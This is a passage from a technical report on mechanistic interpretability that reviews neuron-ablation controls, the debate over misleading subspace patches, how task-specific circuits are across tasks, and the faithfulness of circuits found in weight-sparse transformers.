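
The random control tests whether the selected neurons matter more than others under the same intervention. They could matter more for at least two reasons: they carry the answer, or they supply a constant signal that the model needs to answer any question of this kind. In either case, zeroing the selected group should have a large effect and zeroing a random group should have little, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations, however many random groups a researcher tests.

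Selection makes this problem more likely. Yavuz looked for neurons with large effects under zero ablation, and a neuron with a large constant activation can have such an effect without carrying any information about the question. Randomly chosen neurons rarely have such an effect, so the selected group beats the random one partly because of how Yavuz chose it.

Additive effects and transfer to new questions do not show that a neuron group carries the answer either. A constant signal can have additive effects, and it should transfer because it does not depend on the question. If a group is said to represent Paris but matters just as much for a question about another capital, that is a reason to doubt the claim.

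However, the result does not rule out neurons that carry the answer in other layers or at earlier tokens. The effect is also fairly small, since none of the 4,096 subsets removed even half of the margin.

### From Scar to Simba in smaller models

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps. The answer to the first step is called the bridge. In "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the bridge is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz also asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, with France as the bridge, and the continent of the country whose capital is Nairobi, with Kenya as the bridge.

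Yavuz tested three models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each answered nearly all the single steps but only 11 or 12 of the 20 full questions. The analysis included only questions that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1. The margin is the score for the first token of the answer minus the score for the first token of the bridge.

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone, for example "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". The answer flips when the model comes to prefer the bridge:

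| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, range | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

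The three models' generated answers began with the bridge in 9, 9 and 8 cases. The Lion King question was among those that flipped in all three models, and the smallest subsets that flipped it had 4, 8 and 7 neurons. In eight of the 28 flipped cases, a single neuron was enough.

These neurons passed a test that the first group failed. Patching in their values from an unrelated question lowered the margin considerably, so their activations depend on the question in a way that matters. But this control also shows that much of the effect has nothing to do with the bridge. In the following table, 1 means that the intervention removes the whole margin:

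| Median effect relative to the margin | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the question's own first step | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Values from another two-step question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Same neurons on another question, with values from that question's first step | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

About half of the effect occurs even when the new values come from a question with a different bridge. Such values can disrupt "Scar" without containing anything about Simba. The matching values raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 while lowering the answer's by 3.7, so they do more than disrupt. The low numbers in the last row show that the groups are largely specific to their own questions, unlike the group in the first study. Yavuz does not claim that the groups encode only the bridge.

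The flip is also hard to interpret as a change in an intermediate step, because the patched values come from the last token of the first-step question, where the model is about to answer "Simba". Patching them in could therefore transfer a finished answer. That would explain the flip even if the model never uses these neurons to work out the bridge when it answers the full question.

The change to "Simba" in Goodfire's example also does not show which information the removed neurons held. A model that can no longer complete the second step may fall back on the bridge, which is the result of the first. Yavuz's models typically answered with the bridge when they got a two-step question wrong without any intervention. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing a separately selected group of neurons also changed "Scar" to "Simba".

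### Disjoint subsets and the model's confidence

In 17 of the 28 flipped cases across the three models, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. For those questions, it would be wrong to single out one subset as responsible. This is the same problem as with the nearly disjoint IOI circuits, but at the scale of a few neurons.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. At a margin of 4, the model assigns the answer's first token about 55 times the probability of the bridge's first token. Yavuz calls the link with confidence exploratory because the threshold of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results, and because low-margin questions may differ from the others in other ways.

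Arithmetic implies some link between the size of the margin and whether separate groups of neurons can each flip the answer. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and the effects add up. With a margin of 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so two separate groups of five can each do it. With a margin of 4, it takes nine, and any two groups of nine must overlap. In general, if effects add up and no neuron works in the opposite direction, two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer only if the full group's effect is more than twice the margin.

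The arithmetic probably does not explain all the cases. The median effect was below twice the margin in every model, so at most half of the questions could have had an effect that large, but in Llama and Gemma more than half had disjoint subsets. Yavuz also found that subsets had a smaller effect on average than the sum of their neurons' separate effects, which suggests some real redundancy within the groups.

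The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group per question. "Smallest" and "disjoint" refer only to subsets of the 12 selected neurons, and Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin without checking the generated text. In the Lion King case, Yavuz did check the text from four subsets in Qwen3-1.7B. All four produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons.

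Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, because Qwen3-32B did not fit in the available memory. The results therefore do not refute Goodfire's example. Replacing the 18 neurons' activations with values from other riddles would show whether they carry something specific to the riddle in that example.

### Patching a direction

A patch can also mislead by carrying real information along a path the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, instead of whole neurons. Researchers patch directions because a model may spread one piece of information over many neurons.

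Let a_A and a_B be a component's activations on prompts A and B, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

This gives the activation its value from A along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The misleading case combines two directions:

- A disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it.
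- A dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts.

Patching either one alone does nothing. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y. It has three hidden neurons with values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and y = 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so the signal travels only through h₃. Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5:

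| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ as whole neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch raises the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1, which requires h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed h₃. But no input makes h₂ equal 2. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that h₁ and h₂ together carry x to the output, although they play no part in the network's normal operation.

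### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads tell the name movers whether to avoid the first or the second name, and the MLP block in layer 8 lies between them. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this block. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They searched both in this block and in the residual stream just after it, then tested the directions on new names and sentence templates:

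| Patched | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value above 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP block removed nearly half of the margin, but most of this effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole block, which gives every neuron a value it takes on a real prompt, slightly raised the margin instead. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same kind of test, so the search can also find directions the model uses.

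An MLP block has many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on the output. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the block learned.

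They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but it stopped working when they removed the disconnected part. They also showed that a common method of editing facts is roughly equivalent to such a patch in many layers. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

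Another possible explanation is that the MLP block contains two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because their argument predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all these blocks took part in the task.

### The reply

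Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore. A direction that follows this variation will usually have a disconnected part, even if the model uses that direction.

Wu and colleagues use the example of h₃ in the tiny network, which both sides accept as the true path. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction gives 5, but Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along the connected part alone gives 1.8. The true path would therefore count as an illusion by the test that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

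This result depends on the length of the connected part. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the connected part gives 5 when rescaled to that length. Rescaling therefore removes the mismatch here, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the mismatch larger. The test still fails to separate the true path from the misleading direction h₁ + h₂ in this network. After rescaling, the two have the same connected part, so both give 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the true path's result. The test is more informative in GPT-2, because hundreds of independent combinations of neurons reach the output instead of one.

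Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the direction in the MLP block flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a patch can remove a large share of the margin while hardly changing the model's behaviour. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the patch has removed about half of the margin. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

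The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may not work for other pairs. Such a patch may also only make the model return the other prompt's answer. The same concern applies to Yavuz's patches from the first step, although Yavuz tested the selected neurons on rephrased questions and found that the subsets ranked almost the same.

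Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues about much of what happens in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had the intended effect on about 70 per cent of prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the MLP block. They too conclude that the block carries hardly any information about the position of the names. The two groups disagree mainly about cases where a patch does work through a dormant path. Wu and colleagues would regard such a case as an interesting discovery about the model's latent structure, whereas Makelov and colleagues regard it as misleading about how the model computes its answer.

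A dormant path is not enough to support a circuit explanation, because the explanation is a claim about the intact model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for learned features, which can help control a model even when the explanation of how they work is wrong. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that token, then checking which components write to the direction and which read it.

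## Task circuits compared with the circuits of other tasks

Yavuz's first group of 12 neurons mattered about equally for every question about capitals. A whole circuit can likewise matter as much for other tasks as for its own. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by comparing the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits.

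### From example circuits to a task circuit

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions. The five main models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Most circuit studies average each component's score over all prompts. Li and Subramani instead built a separate circuit for each example from the 10 per cent of components with the largest estimated effects. The task circuit S contains every component that appears in at least half of these example circuits. They measure consistency as reuse, the average share of an example circuit Cᵢ that belongs to the task circuit:

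reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

They used either attention heads and MLP blocks (block level) or single MLP neurons (neuron level) as units. They also used two gradient methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP treats attention patterns and normalisation as constants when computing gradients.

Median reuse with EAP-IG was 88.6 per cent at the block level, so most of each example's circuit was shared across the task. At the neuron level, median reuse was only about 4 per cent.

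High reuse does not show that the recurring components perform the task. Li and Subramani also tracked block-level circuits during the training of another model, OLMo-2-1B, using a stricter threshold of 95 per cent of examples. Reuse was highest, at 44 to 67 per cent, in the first 32 billion training tokens, when the model was still near chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks, so the components that recurred at that stage were not a working mechanism for those tasks.

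### The matched random set

Removing any large part of a network does some damage. The first control is therefore a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. Li and Subramani define necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

If a model gets every sum right when intact, 70 per cent right without the random set, and 10 per cent right without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.6.

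A random control set cannot always match a circuit exactly at the block level. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, leaving none for the control. The random set must contain fewer blocks or overlap with the circuit, which makes the score harder to interpret. Neuron circuits leave plenty of neurons for the control.

Random sets of heads can also show whether a circuit is unusual for its size. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that distinguishes sprays of particles produced by top quarks from those produced by light quarks and gluons. Their circuit, made up of six of the model's 16 heads, reached 97.3 per cent of the full model's score with the other ten heads switched off. But random sets of six heads reached about 89 per cent on average, and 8 of the 200 tested matched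 or beat the circuit. There are 8,008 possible sets of six, so if the sample is representative, about 320 would do at least as well.

### Another task's circuit as the control

Comparing a circuit with a random set of components cannot show whether the circuit is specific to one task. Suppose a model has 100 components and every task depends on the same ten. A search on any task finds those ten, and removing them hurts performance far more than removing ten others at random. Every task's circuit passes the random control, even though all the circuits are identical.

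Removing another task's circuit exposes this. Let Δ(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A after the removal of task B's circuit. The specificity gap for task A is

Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

The specificity measure defined at the start of this report compares the damage across tasks when one circuit is removed. Li and Subramani instead compare different circuits on the same task, so a task that is easy to disrupt does not distort the comparison. In the example with ten shared components, the gap is 0.

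These are the averages over the five models and six tasks:

| | Blocks, EAP-IG | Blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap in percentage points, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap in percentage points, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

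At the block level, removing a task's own circuit did only slightly more damage than removing another task's. RelP's average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13 to 14 points, while the other three models had gaps close to zero. Removing RelP's block-level circuits also did little more damage than removing random sets, so little of the damage could be specific to a task.

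Neuron circuits were much more task-specific. Most pairs of tasks had circuits that overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the two closely related ARC tasks. Results were similar under mean ablation at both levels. Because mean ablation preserves constant signals, the neuron circuits' effects probably do not come mainly from such a signal, unlike the effect of Yavuz's first group.

### Why the block-level gap is so small

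Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because the model has few MLP blocks to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10 per cent of components is 24. Nearly all of the 24 ranked highest by EAP-IG are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 MLP blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 0.85 however different the tasks are. In both Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical.

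The gap also shrinks when accuracy can't fall much further. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, removing the addition circuit from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on addition by 99 points, and removing another task's circuit also lowered it by 99 points on average. On the hard ARC questions, the two drops were 41 and 40 points. The model normally answers about 69 per cent of these correctly, so both ablations left it close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A gap near zero here means that both ablations broke the model, but it doesn't show that both circuits contribute equally to the task. Removing smaller circuits leaves more room for a difference. When circuits included only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

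The block-level circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks and early layers, and RelP selects more heads and later layers. A researcher who sees only one circuit could easily mistake a bias of the method for a property of the task.

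### Removing the shared and task-only parts

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the components they share and those found in only one. The clearest figures come from the first version of the paper, which used an older gradient method. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the components that the addition circuit shared with another task's circuit lowered accuracy by about 97 points on addition and about 38 points on other tasks. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and about 18 points on other tasks. Removing the components found only in the other task's circuit generally did little harm.

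The two drops for addition sum to far more than 100 points, so the task seems to need both parts, like the AND arrangement in the first section. Li and Subramani conclude that task-only components account for a modest part of circuit performance. This conclusion fits the ARC and colour questions, where removing these components hurt the target task only slightly more than the others, but it understates their role in addition. The comparison with other tasks is rough because accuracy on addition can fall to zero, while guessing still gets some multiple-choice questions right.

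In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. The three heads differ in where they attend from the last token of the prompt:

- Head 4.10 gives 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. Such a head is an "attention sink", which directs most of its attention to a token that says little about the task.
- Head 15.18 gives 74 per cent to the body of the prompt, more than 99.9 per cent of the model's heads do. It attends strongly to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI.
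- Head 9.21 divides most of its attention between the opening marker and the body of the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.

Head 15.18 looks like a general-purpose head for finding relevant information. But these figures come from 16 prompts per task and show only where the heads read, not what they write or what the 14 MLP blocks do.

### General machinery or units that are too coarse

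The overlap between circuits may arise because the model uses the same general mechanisms for many tasks, or because a single block contains several separate mechanisms that block-level ablation cannot distinguish. Li and Subramani discuss both explanations and do not regard them as mutually exclusive.

The neuron results support the second explanation. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so zeroing the block to remove a few relevant ones also removes thousands of others. *Weight Patching* (2026) restored neurons instead of removing them and found similar specificity. Restoring 2,000 neurons selected for one instruction-following task usually helped that task most, although it also helped others somewhat.

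Learned features gave nearly the same result as neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested features. The average specificity gap, as a share of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3 per cent for features, 29.7 per cent for neurons and −0.2 per cent for blocks. Features recurred somewhat more than neurons (17.3 per cent reuse compared with 9.4 per cent), but most of this difference came from addition. Circuits made of these finer units were thus more task-specific than circuits made of blocks, but less consistent.

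In the IOI task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing the top 10 per cent of features for each individual example reduced the correct name's log-probability by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. This inference is plausible, but the second intervention removed over 1,000 features per example, so the comparison does not control for the number removed.

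Circuits built from coarse units can still differ between tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes but selected edges between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, their arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the task of naming the object in a given box. The circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on arithmetic.

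These results are consistent with Li and Subramani's, because one study ran circuits alone and the other removed them. Two circuits can share components that both tasks need and still differ in what they can do alone. Suppose arithmetic needs components R and A, and the box task needs R and B. Removing either circuit breaks both tasks, because both need R. But when run alone, the circuit {R, A} can do only arithmetic, and {R, B} can do only the box task.

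Heads can be consistent and specific if researchers select them differently. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified heads that write similar outputs for different prompts of the same task. On average, 73 per cent of a task's heads recurred across two prompting styles, while unrelated tasks often used different heads.

A shared head also does not necessarily have the same function in every task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models prompts that listed which arrows in a small diagram were present, then asked about one of them. They made Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answer about a different arrow by editing an early activation while leaving the prompt unchanged. The answer switched on all 512 test prompts where the two arrows required different answers.

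They then measured how strongly two later heads responded to each fact. In Gemma, the newly relevant fact's share of the response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other. The same heads had begun to process different information, as one would expect if they were general machinery controlled by the context. Two circuits can therefore contain the same head for different reasons. However, restoring either head's original output reversed less than 2 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither head caused most of the switch.

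Even the consistency of block-level circuits may depend on how similar the examples are. Rai and colleagues changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. For instance, a circuit for finding the first object in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. High reuse among similar prompts therefore does not show that a model has one circuit for the whole task.

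On balance, the evidence supports a mixture of the two explanations. Tasks share necessary components, but block-level ablation makes the overlap look more complete than it is.

### Editing a model by its circuits

Some editing methods change selected weights to alter a particular fact or behaviour. Li and Subramani warn that if many tasks rely on the same MLP blocks, such edits may affect far more than their target. A block's presence in a task's circuit is therefore a poor reason to edit it. The ablation results do not show how large the side effects would be, because an edit usually changes only some of a block's weights and leaves the rest of its function intact. The results apply even less directly to methods that adjust one direction in the residual stream.

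Choosing neurons instead of blocks reduces the damage to other tasks but does not eliminate it. In Gemma 2 2B, addition, the colour questions and the two ARC tasks still lost 26 to 31 per cent of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was removed. Neuron circuits also vary so much between examples that an edit to the recurring neurons could leave the behaviour intact on some prompts. Anyone who edits a model this way needs to test unrelated tasks for damage and new versions of the target task for cases the edit missed.

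## Circuits that hold up better, and how far

Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because ordinary training does nothing to keep tasks separate within a model. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried changing the model rather than the method of finding circuits. They trained transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits in these models are much smaller and easier to read than those in ordinary models. But later tests showed that such a circuit can still work differently from the model it came from.

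### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream (every number in the vector). Models seem to use this freedom to spread concepts over many neurons and to mix several concepts in each one, which researchers call superposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this harder by training "weight-sparse" models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept every weight at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero at the end.

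Their circuits consist of units much smaller than attention heads and MLP blocks. A node is a single neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one residual channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a single non-zero weight.

To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the loss on one task low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is off is set to its average activation over the general training text. Each of the 20 tasks requires choosing between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

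Gao and colleagues found that patching between two similar prompts gave good scores more easily but produced worse circuits, because it leaves unchanged whatever the prompts have in common. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the model that copies the name.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on general text. Ablating a circuit's nodes in the full model badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits also passed a necessity test.

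### A circuit that counts brackets

In one task, the model has to close a Python list with "]" if the list is flat and "]]" if it is nested. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit with three steps:

1. The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 reads the detectors. It attends about equally to every token so far, so its output reflects the average number of opening brackets per token. It writes this average to another residual channel, as a measure of nesting depth.
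3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth signal as its query. When the signal is weak, nearly all of the head's attention goes to a sink that carries no information. When the signal is strong enough, the head attends to the text instead and raises the score of "]]".

The second step suggests two ways to make the model misclassify a list. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, any other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. One bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the list looks flat. Two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so it looks nested. But two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so a long nested list should look flat. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the list look nested.

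Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them. Long lists caused errors in the full model, and those errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the explanation correctly predicted how the intact model would fail on unfamiliar prompts. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Those models may also average brackets, but they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

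### Removing redundant parts by rescaling

The three-step description is simpler than the circuit the search found. Attention in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, partly by repeating the count and partly by copying the result from layer 2. Gao and colleagues removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. The last MLP layer helps turn the signal for "]]" into a prediction. They removed that layer too and scaled up the signal.

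They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, because two signals may look like copies on one task and carry different information elsewhere. They therefore replaced the output of each removed part with a linear function of other signals, and measured how much the loss on general text rose:

| Removed part | Rise in loss when set to zero | Rise in loss with the linear replacement |
|---|---|---|
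| Layer 3's contribution to the depth channel | 0.0040 | 0.0007 |
| Last MLP layer's outputs | 0.00027 | 0.00006 |

The replacements avoided about 80 per cent of the damage in both cases. A scaled copy of layer 2's signal should have been a poor substitute if layer 3 carried a separate one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the redundancy is probably harmless. The rescaling probably hid little, but the remaining 20 per cent of the damage means that the parts are not exact copies, so the test does not rule out that rescaling hid something.

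The simplified circuit is also incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense. If layer 2's count were removed, the full model would probably still have some of layer 3's count, but the simplified circuit would have none. The description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges to the rest of the model, compared with 283 for the six channels it includes.

### Pruned circuits that differ from the model

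Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Among other things, it requires a circuit to keep working when the omitted nodes take values from random texts instead of their averages. They defend using averages, called mean ablation, by arguing that pushing a model into unnatural states should hurt performance much more often than it helps. But a search that tries many combinations of nodes can find the cases where it helps.

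Drori (2026), in the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reports several such exceptions. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and searched for circuits for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The main result mostly replicated. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, two of the three sparse models did, by a smaller factor. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

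Drori then searched for a circuit for a behaviour the model had no reason to learn. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to output "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary pronoun task. The model presumably does detect the gender of names, so part of this circuit may be real, but the link from gender to "when" or "is" must come from the search.

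Attention works differently in the circuit for the ordinary pronoun task than in the full model. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit includes this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still gets the answer because the search kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and barely to anything else. Single nodes can change roles too. One node distinguishes questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence does not depend on whether the sentence is a question.

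The most practical test concerned new prompts. In the IOI task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", which refers to Leo. In every prompt used for the search, the two names had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81 per cent of those prompts right, so it cannot mainly use the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got almost all the same-gender prompts wrong, as they would if they followed the second rule. This is partly because the prompts used in the search could not distinguish the two rules. But someone who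 relied on such a circuit would predict the opposite of what the model usually does on same-gender prompts.

The final normalisation step also helped the small circuits by scaling up what remained, as it does in self-repair. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling improved accuracy on same-gender prompts in one model but reduced it in another, so it does not solve the problem.

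Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but not necessarily weight-sparse training. Drori also set omitted nodes to zero, unlike in the original experiments, after finding that this gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. The results are therefore weaker evidence against circuits that Gao and colleagues checked on the full model, such as the bracket counter, than against circuits chosen only for their size and loss.

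Gao and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply. In a comment under Drori's post, someone who refers to "our experiments" calls the evidence about changed roles "very crisp" but reports that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits. Another comment proposes a tougher test, in which an adversary chooses which omitted nodes to ablate and tries to make the circuit fail. Suppose a circuit omits two nodes that contribute +4 and −4 to the margin. Ablating both leaves the margin unchanged, so the circuit looks faithful. An adversary would ablate only the +4 node, and the margin would fall by 4.

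### Testing single weights in the full model

One way to avoid the problems of pruning is to remove a single weight and leave the rest of the model intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

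If a rule is good, keeping the weight only where the rule applies should prevent most of the damage from ablating it, and keeping the weight only elsewhere should prevent little. For example, suppose ablating a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only where the rule applies limits the rise to 0.001, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If keeping it only elsewhere limits the rise to 0.009, the opposite rule recovers 10 per cent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a rule to recover at least 75 per cent and its opposite to recover at most 25 per cent. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

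They tested each rule on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes the model itself easier to interpret, even if the search for circuits is flawed. But most non-zero weights still have no reliable rule, and the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The method may also miss weights with more complex roles, because the rules can only refer to nearby tokens.

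### Twelve neurons and what remains without them

Sparsity can also apply to activations. Sparse activations make each feature active only occasionally, whereas sparse weights limit which features can affect each other (Leo Gao, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*). Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used sparse activations in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. At most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active on any token.

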